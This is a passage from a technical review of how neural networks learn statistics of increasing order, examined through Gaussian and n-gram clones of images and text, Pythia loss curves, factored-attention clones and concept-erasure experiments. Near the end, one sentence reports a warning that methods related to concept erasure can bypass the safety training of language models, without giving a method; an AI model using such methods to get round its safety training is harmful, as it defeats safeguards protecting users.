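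In the synthetic experiment, W and F are identity matrices, so the 128 components of x are independent. Üre and colleagues set c₀ = 0.4 and c₁ = 0.5, varied c₂ and c₃, and averaged the results over five runs. The classifier had 512 hidden neurons and trained on new examples at every step. Later in training, it did better on the original than on the clone when the higher coefficients were not zero.

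However, this task is easy even without higher-order cumulants. The average of the 128 components has mean 0.4 for the generator's outputs and 0 for noise. With c₂ = c₃ = 0, its standard deviations are 0.044 and 0.088 respectively, so a threshold on this average misclassifies only about 0.1% of examples. Even if the higher coefficients raised the variance of each component to 1, the error would be about 1%. Non-Gaussian structure can still reduce the squared loss that Üre and colleagues plot, but it can improve accuracy only slightly.

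The second experiment uses only the T-shirt class of Fashion-MNIST. Üre and colleagues trained a generator of the form tanh(Fz + b), with 100 random inputs, as part of a GAN. They then replaced tanh with its Hermite expansion up to fifth order, held the coefficient c₁ fixed and varied c₃ and c₅. The classifier again had to separate the generated images from Gaussian noise, and the results agreed with those of the synthetic experiment. The test therefore shows that the network learns in stages to distinguish generated T-shirts from noise, but it doesn't show whether the same is true when the network distinguishes one kind of clothing from another.

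With c₃ = c₅ = 0, the images are linear functions of 100 random numbers, so they vary in at most 100 of 784 directions, while the noise varies in all of them. The covariance alone is therefore a very strong cue for telling the two apart. Üre and colleagues write that a non-zero c₃ adds skewness, but it can do so only through the offsets b, because an odd polynomial of a symmetric Gaussian variable has a symmetric distribution.

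They take the realistic samples as confirmation of their first proposition, that the generator can approximate any distribution with finite moments. That proposition requires more random inputs than data dimensions. The Fashion-MNIST generator has 100 inputs for 784 pixels, so its success does not test the proposition.

### Which cumulants the generator can reach

In a second proposition, Üre and colleagues claim that a polynomial of order ℓ, which has ℓ + 1 coefficients, can match any ℓ + 1 target cumulants. This can't be true, because some combinations of cumulants don't belong to any distribution.

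Let X have mean 0, variance 1, skewness s and kurtosis k = E[X⁴]. A square is never negative, so

0 ≤ E[(X² − sX − 1)²] = k − s² − 1.

A distribution with skewness s must have a kurtosis of at least s² + 1. If the skewness is 2, the kurtosis must be at least 5 and the excess kurtosis at least 2, so no generator can combine that skewness with an excess kurtosis of zero. An experimenter can vary skewness and kurtosis separately only within this limit.

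The proposition also fails for targets that real distributions do have. For the cubic σ above, applied to a standard Gaussian variable, the variance is c₁² + 2c₂² + 6c₃² and the third cumulant is

κ₃ = c₂(6c₁² + 8c₂² + 36c₁c₃ + 108c₃²).

Fixing the variance at 1 limits the size of all three coefficients, so κ₃ cannot exceed about 6.5. A pixel that is white in 1% of images and black in the rest has a skewness of about 9.8, so no cubic of this kind can match its mean, variance and skewness. Higher-order polynomials raise the limit but do not remove it, because a fixed variance bounds every coefficient except c₀, which only shifts the mean.

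The error is in the last step of the proof. Üre and colleagues express the cumulants as polynomials in the coefficients and assume that the resulting equations have a solution. Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a real solution. For example, c² = −1 has none.

They also reduce the problem to a single component of the data. All components share the same few coefficients, which can't individually set the billions of cross-cumulants (cumulants that link different pixels) in an image. In the synthetic experiment, the cross-cumulants are all zero because the components are independent.

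These objections don't affect the measured learning curves, because Üre and colleagues chose coefficients directly and didn't need to reach arbitrary targets. But an experimenter who wants to change only the kurtosis would have to calculate the mean, variance and skewness for each setting and adjust the other coefficients to keep those three constant, where the limits allow it.

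## Clones of text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, so it is meaningless to average tokens 17 and 4,002 or to fit a Gaussian to the labels. Researchers therefore use the frequencies of tokens and of combinations of tokens instead of means and covariances.

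### Token frequencies as moments

Belrose and colleagues prove that these frequencies are moments if the text is in one-hot form. Every position in the sequence gets one component for each token in the vocabulary. The component for the token that stands there is 1 and the others are 0. In their example, the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "pear", and the sequence "apple apple pear" becomes

(1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1).

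The second component, x₂, is 1 if the first token is "pear". The fifth, x₅, is 1 if the third token is "apple". Their product is 1 only if both are true, so

E[x₂x₅] = P(the first token is "pear" and the third is "apple").

The same reasoning works for any moment, because a product of zeros and ones is 1 only when every factor is 1, so its average is the probability that they are all 1. Exponents make no difference, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. So E[x₂²x₅] equals E[x₂x₅], although it is formally a third-order moment.

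An n-gram is usually a run of n adjacent tokens. Belrose and colleagues define an n-gram statistic more broadly, as the probability that n given tokens occur at n given positions. If the positions are not all adjacent, as in the example, the combination is called a skip-gram.

Language models multiply the one-hot vectors by an embedding matrix, which turns each token into a much shorter list of numbers. A second theorem shows that if two sources of text have the same n-gram statistics up to order k, their embeddings have the same moments up to order k, whatever the matrix. This holds because embedding is linear, so a product of k embedding components expands into products of at most k one-hot components.

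Text, unlike images, is made of discrete tokens, which affects how it can be cloned. In a one-hot encoding, a component that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has the third cumulant p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero only if p is 0, ½ or 1. No realistic clone of text can therefore have zero cumulants above the second. But there are only finitely many sequences of a given length, so a maximum-entropy distribution exists for every order. Experimenters can make third- and fourth-order clones of text by counting, which was barely possible with images.

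### What an n-gram clone keeps

Belrose and colleagues counted only sequences of adjacent tokens, because skip-grams would have taken too much memory and storage. For the unigram clone, they drew every token independently, according to its overall frequency. For the bigram clone, they drew each token according to how often it followed the preceding token in the original. For the trigram and 4-gram clones, each draw depended on the preceding two and three tokens, respectively.

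In "the keys to the cabinet are", the agreement between "keys" and "are" involves only two tokens, so it is a second-order statistic. A bigram clone still loses it because the two words are not adjacent. The sequences in the experiment were 2,049 tokens long and contained about 2.1 million pairs of positions, of which only 2,048 were adjacent. A bigram clone resembles an image clone that keeps only the covariances of neighbouring pixels. If a network starts to benefit from a statistic that the bigram clone lacks, it may be a third-order statistic or a second-order statistic of tokens farther apart.

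### The Pythia test

Pythia is a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. The research group EleutherAI made the models and published checkpoints from throughout training. Belrose and colleagues measured how well each checkpoint predicted 4,096 sequences from each clone. Their image experiments also tested networks on clones, but measured accuracy instead of prediction loss.

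The loss is in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character of English. Even a perfect model of a clone can't reach zero loss, because the clone's tokens are random draws. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the source, which is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram clone and 2.04 for the bigram clone.

On both clones, the loss fell to a trough between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The unigram loss reached its trough first. Each step of Pythia's training covers about 2 million tokens, so the troughs came after roughly 130 to 500 million tokens. The random seed barely affected the curves. A much longer learning-rate warm-up, tried on two small models, did not consistently change the curves' shape.

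The first fall in loss and the rise after it match the pattern for images. Once a model has learned some grammar, it gives high probability to words that would fit a real sentence, but those words seldom come next in the clone. The second fall did not occur in the image experiments. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, which they define as a loss that decreases from the start of a sequence to its end. After several hundred tokens of jumbled words, a model can infer that word order carries no information in this text and predict from word frequencies instead.

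To look for this, they plotted the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model at each position in the sequence for six checkpoints. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. By step 1,000, it declined along unigram sequences, and this decline grew after step 8,000. On bigram sequences, a decline appeared only after step 8,000. The timing fits the explanation well for unigrams. But the overall loss on bigram sequences had started to fall at about step 1,024, thousands of steps before the decline along the sequence appeared, so either a weak early effect did not show up in the position plots or something else contributed.

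The trigram and 4-gram losses never rose, though the trigram loss stopped falling for a while around the time the other two were rising. One reason may be that Belrose and colleagues counted trigrams and 4-grams in only a subset of the Pile. In a limited text, many runs of three tokens occur just once, and after such a run a plain 4-gram model can only copy the token that followed it. Long stretches of a 4-gram clone could therefore be real text, and a model should keep improving on real text.

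Late in training, the smaller models' loss on the clones rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models forget the n-gram statistics they learned early, while large models have enough capacity to retain them.

### The same order on natural sentences

As with images, a trained model may do badly on clones simply because they are unlike its training data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) avoids this problem by using no clones. It takes words in natural sentences from the web and compares the probability a model gives each word with the word's n-gram probability in the training corpus. It covers 1,418 checkpoints, including those of the Pythia models and of two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

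In every kind of model, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer and longer n-grams, up to five words. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. This agrees with the Pythia test, but it does not prove that the models compute n-gram statistics. Any model that improves would tend to correlate more with five-word statistics and less with single-word frequencies, because five-word statistics predict real text better.

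Michaelov and colleagues also found that large models moved further from unigram predictions than small ones did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large models do well on clones late in training because they have kept their early n-gram features. Large models could instead have low loss on clones because they are better at inferring the source from context, which would not require them to make n-gram predictions on natural text.

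### Interactions between tokens

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made clones that are limited by the number of tokens that interact, and not by how far apart the tokens are. In a distribution with only pairwise interactions, the probability of a sequence s₁, s₂, … is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of positions, adjacent or not. A three-body interaction adds a term that depends on three tokens jointly and does not split into pairs.

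The order of the interactions is not the order of the moments. Take a sequence of four tokens, each either +1 or −1 with equal probability, in which every token repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. This is a bigram source, and only neighbours interact. Neighbours have a correlation of t = 0.8, tokens two apart t² and tokens three apart t³. The fourth moment is E[s₁s₂s₃s₄] = t², so the fourth cumulant is

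κ₄ = t² − (t·t + t²·t² + t³·t) = −2t⁴,

or about −0.82. The source has a large fourth-order cumulant even though it has no interaction above the second order. With unbounded continuous values, a distribution with only pairwise interactions is a Gaussian, and its higher cumulants vanish. For tokens they don't, so a low-order clone of text leaves out high-order interactions but not high-order moments.

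### Controlling the order with factored attention

Rende and colleagues generate their clones with masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides of it. A transformer combines the tokens through attention, in which each position takes a weighted sum of information from other positions. Normally the weights depend on the tokens. In factored attention, the weight Aᵢⱼ depends only on the positions i and j, and a separate matrix V describes which tokens go together. With a single layer, the score for token α at the hidden position i is

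Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V(α, sⱼ).

Each term contains one visible token, so the hidden token interacts with the others one at a time, and the model is pairwise. Squaring this layer's output before passing it to a second layer gives products of two visible tokens, so the hidden token can interact with two others at once, a third-order interaction. Each further squaring doubles the number of factors, so n layers can represent interactions up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. (The paper's appendix gives n + 1 in one place, which is correct only for one or two layers.) Clones from two, four and six layers have maximum orders of 3, 9 and 33.

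These numbers are upper limits, and the model can't represent every interaction within them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a general interaction among 33 given positions would have 10¹³² adjustable values, while the six-layer model has about 48 million weights, so it can represent only a tiny, structured fraction of such interactions. The limits also aren't strict in practice, because Rende and colleagues added layer normalisation to stabilise training. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation computed from the activations, and the resulting ratio is not a polynomial of fixed degree, so in principle it allows interactions of any order.

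### Sampling the clones

An ordinary language model generates text from left to right. A masked model has no such order, and repeatedly hiding and redrawing tokens may not work either, because the predictions of a trained network for different positions need not belong to any common distribution. Rende and colleagues therefore used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a Monte Carlo method, with these steps:

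1. Start from a real sequence in the test set.
2. Hide one token and draw a replacement from the model's prediction.
3. Compute the score of the old and the new sequence. The score adds up, over all positions, the raw output (before conversion to a probability) that the model gives to the token standing there when that token is hidden.
4. Accept or reject the replacement by a rule that makes each sequence appear, in the long run, in proportion to the exponential of its score.

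They applied this to 620 sequences of 128 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and proposed 2,560 changes to each sequence, or 20 per position. A clone from the two-layer model contains passages such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". The output of a four-layer BERT, a standard masked transformer with no set limit on the order, is nearly grammatical.

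As a check, they continued the sampling to 70 proposals per position and found that a transformer trained on the original data had a very similar loss on the resulting text. Every chain starts from a real story, and they concede that some of its correlations may remain, which would introduce interactions above the intended order.

Another problem is that the score counts each interaction once for every token involved, which longer sampling can't fix. Suppose two tokens agree 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. Each token's output then favours agreement by log 9, and the score adds the two, so the algorithm as written produces agreement at odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. It would count three-body interactions three times. The maximum order stays the same, but the clone would not reproduce the original's frequencies, even for pairs. Comparing the clone's token and pair frequencies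 with the original's would show the size of the error.

### A control with four-body interactions

Before using real text, Rende and colleagues tested factored attention on an artificial dataset with known interactions. The sequences had 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10 and came from a distribution with only four-body interactions. They could calculate the exact prediction for each token and sample from it directly, so the double counting does not arise.

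A one-layer model levelled off at the loss of the best two-body approximation, and a two-layer model at the loss of the best three-body approximation. A three-layer model reached the lowest possible loss after plateaus at the two-body and three-body levels. The weights of its last layer changed first, then those of the middle layer, then those of the first.

A simplified calculation explains this order. Let the tokens be ordinary numbers with mean zero, and let a two-layer model predict x₀ from the others as

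Σⱼ aⱼ(xⱼ + λⱼ²), with λⱼ = Σₖ Bⱼₖxₖ,

where a holds the last layer's weights and B the first layer's. The xⱼ outside the square comes from a connection that skips the first layer. Near zero weights, the gradient for B almost vanishes, because it is proportional to both a and λ, but the gradient for a does not. So a moves first and approaches C⁻¹h, where C is the covariance matrix of the visible tokens and h lists their covariances with x₀. A small B then grows or decays depending on the third-order moments E[xᵢxⱼxₖ]. If the data are Gaussian and there is a slight penalty on large weights, it decays to zero.

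This resembles the single neuron that learns class means before covariances, but the result is partly built into the architecture because extra layers make higher orders possible. The calculation doesn't predict how long each stage lasts. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) points to a related cause of plateaus in transformers that learn n-gram rules from context. Solutions that use only part of the n-gram are nearly stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero and training slows down.

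### Results on real text

Rende and colleagues then trained standard transformers on original text and tested them on the clones. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the four-layer BERT had similar losses on all clones for about the first 20 epochs. Its loss stopped improving after about 60 epochs on the low-order clones but kept falling on the highest-order clone.

The TinyStories experiment, also with BERT, ran for 100,000 steps:

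| Source of the clone | Maximum order | Loss on the clone after step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two factored layers | 3 | Hardly changes |
| Four factored layers | 9 | Falls until about step 30,000, then levels off |
| Six factored layers | 33 | Falls until the end |
| Standard BERT | No set limit | Falls until the end |

The curves coincided for about the first 6,000 steps, but BERT learned little during the initial plateau, which lasted about 5,000 of these. The overlap is therefore informative only for the last 1,000 of these steps, when the loss was dropping quickly. A two-layer GPT-Neo, which predicts the next token as most current language models do, had no such plateau. Its loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the high-order clones kept falling.

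The losses on the clones level off without rising much, unlike Pythia's loss on unigrams and bigrams. The clones are closer to real text, since even the simplest one keeps three-body interactions across the whole sequence. All five BERT runs started from the same weights, as in the image experiments by Refinetti and colleagues, but GPT-Neo gave consistent results across different random seeds.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar. The models learned the most abstract, global statistics first and relatively local dependencies later, and their early overgeneralisations gradually disappeared. Some other studies find that simple local patterns come first. This result need not contradict those from clones, because the number of tokens a statistic involves is separate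 from its abstractness and the distance it spans. A global regularity may therefore involve fewer tokens than a local one.

### Training on cloned text

Neither Belrose and colleagues nor Rende and colleagues trained a language model on a clone, so their experiments give no point of divergence for text. Other researchers have trained models on altered or cloned text, mostly to answer different questions.

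The earliest of these experiments tested word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a masked language model, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on tasks with ordinary sentences. It was on average only 3.3 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on the unaltered text. The gap was 1.3 points when the shuffling kept runs of four words together, and 18 points when the training corpus consisted of words drawn independently by frequency.

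A shuffled sentence still contains the same words, so it keeps many high-order statistics about which words occur together. Only the corpus of independently drawn words comes close to a clone that matches the original's statistics only up to a definite order, and even there Sinha and colleagues kept multi-word names intact. Fine-tuning also gave every model a chance to learn word order from real sentences. The scores come from finished models, so they don't show the order in which the models learned.

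Two later studies trained on n-gram clones in the strict sense, as a brief preparation for training on English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found that briefly training a model on an artificial language of interleaved brackets, in which every opening bracket is eventually closed, lowered its later loss on web text. They then replaced the language with its unigram, bigram and trigram clones. Results improved from the unigram to the bigram to the trigram clone, but all three did worse than the original language. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the distributional simplicity bias might apply here too. But the ranking measures how useful each clone was as preparation, not when a network begins to use the structure that the clone lacks.

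In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) cloned sequences generated by 1,000 recurrent networks with random weights. Training on the original sequences made models more robust to noise in their later training text. Clones with the same unigram, bigram or trigram statistics gave almost none of this benefit, so Guo and colleagues attribute it to longer-range structure. Both studies ran their final test on natural text rather than on the dataset that the clones imitated, so neither is a train-on-clone test in the sense used for images.

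Controlled changes to training text are possible even at a fairly large scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a project that trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with different material filtered out. A train-on-clone test for text would be much smaller, training one small model on the Pile and an identical one on a bigram clone, then comparing their losses on real text. Since Pythia's troughs came within 256 steps, a few hundred steps might be enough for the loss curves to separate.

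The entropies from the Pythia test limit how late the separation could come. On real text with the same frequencies, a model that uses only the preceding token can't have a loss below 2.04 bits per byte, and one that uses only overall token frequencies can't go below 2.89. A model trained on the bigram clone would therefore level off at 2.04 at best. Once the loss of the model trained on the Pile falls below 2.04, that model must be using something the bigram clone lacks, though it may have started earlier.

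## What agreeing and diverging curves can and cannot show

Suppose a network trained on a clone and a network trained on the original both label 40% of the real test images correctly after the same number of steps. The statistics that the clone keeps are then enough to reach 40% accuracy at that step, with this architecture and training procedure. But the network trained on the original could learn from anything in the photographs, so it may have used different statistics to reach 40%.

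### Equal accuracy, different answers

We can infer least from equal accuracy when that accuracy is low, because two networks may then be right about different images. The Gaussian clone matches the original only in this low range. Two ten-class networks with 40% accuracy could be right about all the same images or about entirely different ones. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 16% of the images. Two networks with accuracy a must both be right on at least 2a − 1 of the test set, if that number is positive, so at 92% accuracy both must be right on at least 84%.

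An experimenter can learn more by storing each network's answer to every test image. The 16% is too low a baseline for the overlap, though, because some images are easier than others. Refinetti and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks tend to fit the same easy examples first, and that deep networks begin with examples that shallow models also classify correctly. Suppose each network has a 70% chance of being right on the easier half of the images and a 10% chance on the rest. Both are then right on 25% of the test set, even if they have nothing else in common. A better baseline is the overlap between two networks trained on the original dataset with the images in different orders. If the clone-trained network agrees with them as often as they agree with each other, the clone accounts for both the individual answers and the average accuracy.

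A confusion matrix shows which mistakes a network makes by recording how often it gives each label to images of each class. A network that relied on background colour might mistake many birds for ships, while one that relied on outlines might mistake them for aeroplanes. Two networks can have the same matrix but make their mistakes on different images, so it also helps to check how often they give the same wrong label to the same image. If wrong labels were random, this would happen on 11% of the images that both get wrong. A much higher figure would be better evidence that the networks use the same cues than agreement on correct answers, which two good classifiers reach whatever cues they use.

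Some early agreement between the curves is uninformative. The networks start from the same weights, so their accuracy is the same at step 0. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, they then learn how common the labels are before they use the input. With ten equally common classes, this gives 10% accuracy whatever the images look like, so the curves become informative only once they are clearly above 10%. Even then, agreement with the full-covariance clone shows that covariances matter only if the isotropic clone has already diverged. Refinetti and colleagues made an isotropic clone of CIFAR-10 but don't state at which step its curve diverges from the baseline.

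Accuracy can also lag behind changes in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes small networks trained on modular arithmetic, whose test accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. Measurements inside these networks show that the mechanism that eventually solves the task grows gradually during the plateau. An image classifier could likewise be building edge detectors while its accuracy still matches that of a network trained on the Gaussian clone.

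### Test images with conflicting cues

Two networks can give identical answers on every photograph and still use different statistics. If colour and outline indicate the same label in every test image, a network that uses only colour will give the same answers as one that uses only outline. Telling them apart requires images in which the cues conflict, such as those Belrose and colleagues made by giving images of one class the means and covariances of another.

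In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) made such images in a different way. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If the statistics of the images are the same at every position, the average squared amplitudes determine the covariance, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish cotton from lace in photographic patches of 16 × 16 pixels, then tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes.

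When the network first began to learn, its loss was about the same on ordinary patches and on patches with swapped phases, so it was classifying by amplitudes and ignoring the phases. Later its loss became higher on the swapped patches. This is evidence that it had started to use the phases, because it was trained on real images and the swapped phases indicated the wrong class. The curves are averages over eight random starts, so they don't depend on a single set of starting weights.

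The swap does not completely isolate the covariance, because amplitudes also vary from image to image, and this variation can contain higher-order structure, such as differences in contrast. The separation is even less complete for photographs of objects. These can vary with position, for example with sky at the top and grass at the bottom, so swapping their phases can also change the mean and covariance.

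Researchers can also look inside a network for the relevant mechanism. Chang and Bergen (2025), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that language models form a subnetwork for bigram predictions early in training. This complements the tests on cloned text, where a low loss shows only that a model predicts bigram sequences well.

### Three readings of a divergence

When the clone-trained network falls behind, the usual explanation is that the network trained on the original data has begun to benefit from a statistic the clone lacks. But clipping or sampling may also have introduced errors in the statistics the clone should keep. Or the clone-trained network may have learned the right statistics but be unable to apply them to photographs, because its features and internal scaling fit noise-like images.

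An additional training set can help decide between each pair of explanations. None of the clone studies has run the comparisons proposed below.

| Explanations to separate | Additional training set | Result and what it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Missing statistic or faulty clone | Original images, mapped linearly to the means and covariances measured on the finished clone | Early divergence favours a fault, late divergence a missing statistic |
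| Faulty clone or poor transfer | A corrected clone that looks the same but matches the means and covariances better | Later divergence favours a fault, no change favours poor transfer |
| Missing statistic or poor transfer | Photographs from all classes, mapped linearly to the mean and covariance of a randomly assigned class | Later divergence than with the Gaussian clone favours poor transfer, no change a missing statistic |

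In the last training set, an image labelled "frog" might start as a photograph of a truck. The experimenter applies a linear map chosen so that all images labelled "frog" together have the mean and covariance of real frog images. The resulting images are fairly natural and contain edges and objects, but these are much the same for every label, so the classes differ mainly in mean and covariance. They also differ in the map applied to them, and a network can detect traces of it.

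### Erasing low-order differences

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) tried the opposite intervention. They removed differences in mean and covariance between the classes and kept the higher-order structure of the images. This tests whether low-order statistics are necessary, whereas a clone can show that they are sufficient for some accuracy.

LEACE gives every class the same mean while changing the images as little as possible. QLEACE gives every class the same covariance too. Quirke and Belrose prove that if all moments up to order N are the same in every class, no polynomial of degree N in the pixel values can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. Such a polynomial has the same average output for every class, and replacing its varying output with this average can't raise the expected loss. Linear classifiers therefore do no better than a constant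 guess after LEACE, and neither do quadratic ones after QLEACE. Deep networks can still learn from the remaining differences between classes.

Quirke and Belrose measured how hard that is by the area under a learning curve, with validation loss plotted against the number of training examples. A smaller area means faster learning. They also tried a gradient method that adjusts the pixels directly until almost no quadratic information is left. For CIFAR-10 images with every pixel rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, they report these areas:

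| Network | Unedited | Equal means (LEACE) | Equal means and covariances (QLEACE) | Nearly equal means and covariances (gradient method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 5.37 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 9.29 |

The results for the two simpler networks are what the distributional simplicity bias would suggest. Equalizing the class means increases the area by 17 to 19%, and equalizing the covariances increases it by 54 to 60%. But equalizing the means barely affects ConvNeXt, and it learns far faster from images edited with QLEACE than from unedited ones.

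Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. QLEACE applies a different linear map to each class. Each map skews the hypercube of valid images in its own way, and an expressive network can learn to recognise the skew. ConvNeXt and Swin learned this cue after about 16 passes through the data, when their loss suddenly dropped. The cue lowered the validation loss, so the validation images must carry it too. In a train-on-clone test, where the test images are untouched photographs, such a cue would instead mislead the network and cause an early divergence.

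The gradient method did not backfire, and it raised ConvNeXt's area by only about 5%. Yet early in training, ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of Belrose and colleagues' edited images to the class whose mean and covariance they had been given. A network can evidently use low-order statistics when they are available and do nearly as well without them. Neither a clone nor an edited test image would have revealed this. However, the two experiments used different training recipes, and the area combines results from training sets of many sizes, so it doesn't show what happens at a given step.

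The research on low-order statistics also comes closest to practical advice about shortcuts with these methods. Quirke and Belrose consider LEACE reliable for making a feature less salient and harder to learn, but advise caution with quadratic erasure. They mention gender and race as sensitive information that concept erasure can make less salient, and warn that closely related methods can bypass the safety training of language models. Clones can only show that a simple cue such as average colour is enough for the accuracy reached so far. We can't tell from a statistic's order whether relying on it is a mistake.

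Anyone who edits training data should also check what the network does with the remaining data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study in which deleting some people's personal information from a training text could make a model memorise more of the remaining personal information.

### Statistics that help without identifying the class

Altering a statistic can change a learning curve even if that statistic contains no information about the label. Ricci and colleagues showed this with three versions of the cotton and lace patches. They left the first version unedited. In the second, they set every amplitude to one, so only the phases distinguished the classes. In the third, they left the cotton patches unchanged and gave the lace patches the amplitudes of cotton. Again only the phases distinguished the classes, but the amplitudes fell with frequency as they do in natural images.

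Setting the amplitudes to one delayed learning considerably. Using the shared natural amplitudes instead removed much of the delay, although they contained no information about which patch was cotton. A ResNet18 trained on ten broad classes of ImageNet photographs behaved similarly, as did networks trained on classes from CIFAR-100. All images had the same norm, so a difference in total contrast can't explain the delay.

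A simplified model explains the effect. Its inputs have N components and belong to two classes that have the same covariance and differ only in the phase of one wave. A single neuron starts with an overlap of about 1/√N with this wave. The class difference lowers the neuron's loss by an amount proportional to λ² times the fourth power of the overlap, where λ is the variance of the inputs along the wave. This amount is about 1/N² if λ is 1, but rises to about 1/N if λ is about √N, which is as large as an ordinary signal in the covariance would be at the start. With equal variance in all directions, the neuron needs roughly N³ examples, as it does for a spike in the fourth cumulant. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that about N examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough if the important directions have much larger variances. They have not proved this because they did not compute one of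 the noise terms.

In a simulation with N = 300, the neuron first turned towards all directions of large variance, then lost its overlap with those that didn't help to separate the classes. So a clone with the wrong covariance may diverge because the error slows the learning of other features, even if the network would never have used the covariance to classify. The erasure experiments show a similar side effect. A milder method that removes directions in which the classes have very different variances often made the images easier to learn than LEACE alone did. Quirke and Belrose suspect that it acts as data augmentation.

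### Why no result belongs to the third order

If training on the WGAN clone gives higher accuracy than training on the Gaussian clone, the cause could be the third-order cumulants, higher-order ones or a combination. A better generator would not identify the cause, because any clone with nonzero third-order cumulants also has nonzero cumulants of higher order.

One could still isolate the odd orders by replacing a random half of the images x in every class with their reflections 2μ − x, where μ is the class mean. The clone studies do not include this test. Reflection reverses the sign of every odd central moment and preserves the even ones, so the mixture has zero third and fifth cumulants but the same mean, covariance and fourth cumulants as the original images. If a network trained on this mixture still matched the baseline after the Gaussian clone had diverged from it, third cumulants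 could not explain the Gaussian clone's disadvantage. A divergence would be harder to interpret, since half the images would look like photographic negatives and some pixel values would need clipping.

The clones also don't show whether networks favour low-order patterns because they are low-order. Biderman and colleagues offer an alternative, that networks may favour frequent patterns, which happen to be low-order. Both explanations predict the same sequence of curves, so distinguishing them would require artificial data in which the low-order patterns are rare.

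### Does only part of each cumulant matter?

The WGAN and CIFAR-5m curves stay together until about step 1,000, long after the Gaussian curve has left them. Since the higher cumulants of the two generative clones probably differ, Refinetti and colleagues infer that only part of each cumulant matters in between, for example a low-rank part. A low-rank approximation of the third cumulants has the form

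κ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) ≈ Σᵣ cᵣ vᵣ,ᵢ vᵣ,ⱼ vᵣ,ₖ,

where each vᵣ is a direction in pixel space and cᵣ its strength. Ten such directions need about 31,000 numbers for CIFAR-10, compared with the 4.8 billion distinct third-order cumulants.

The argument works only if the two clones differ enough to produce a visible gap in accuracy, but Refinetti and colleagues measured only the clones' means and covariances. Suppose the WGAN clone gets every higher cumulant wrong by 20%, and the loss of accuracy is proportional to the error. The Gaussian clone lacks these cumulants, so its error is 100%. If the smallest visible gap is 1 percentage point, the Gaussian curve separates when the higher cumulants contribute 1 point of accuracy. The WGAN curve separates only when they contribute 5 points, which could be much later in training. A network that depended on the full cumulants would then produce the same long agreement.

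For a single neuron, however, the conclusion follows from algebra. The third cumulants enter its weight update only through the sums Σκ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ)wⱼwₖ over j and k, one for each input i. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,072 of these sums, and nothing else in the cumulants affects that step. A wide network's update combines the weights of many pairs of neurons, so the same argument puts no useful limit on how much of the cumulants can affect it.

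A direct test would compare the third cumulants of filter responses, which can be computed without the full table of cumulants. For a filter with weights w, the third cumulant is the average of (w·(x − μ))³, which takes one pass through the images. The test would compute this on photographs, WGAN images and CIFAR-5m, first for the first-layer filters of a ResNet18 at step 500 and then for random filters of the same size. If the three datasets agreed along the learned filters but differed along the random ones, this would support the idea that the network depends on a part that both clones reproduce. If they agreed along both, the clones might simply be accurate. Until someone measures this, the long agreement shows that the errors in the WGAN clone reduce accuracy only slightly before step 1,000, but it doesn't explain why they have so little effect.

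### Pixels, steps and axes

The order of a statistic depends on how the image is represented. Linear changes, such as a Fourier transform or a different set of colour axes, preserve the order because a Gaussian remains Gaussian, but non-linear changes can alter it. Converting an ordinary image file's pixel values to physical light intensity is non-linear because the file stores brightness on a compressed scale. A clone that is Gaussian in the stored values therefore has higher-order cumulants in light intensity, so "second-order" describes a statistic of the stored pixel values rather than of the scene.

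The change is more drastic for patches and learned features. A clone that kept the full distribution of every 8 × 8 patch would contain local edges, which have high-order cumulants, but might lose the simple correlation between the top and bottom of the image that a Gaussian clone keeps. The two clones therefore could not be ranked in a hierarchy. If the patch clone's curve agreed with the original data's curve for longer than the Gaussian clone's did, the spatial range of its statistics might explain more than their order.

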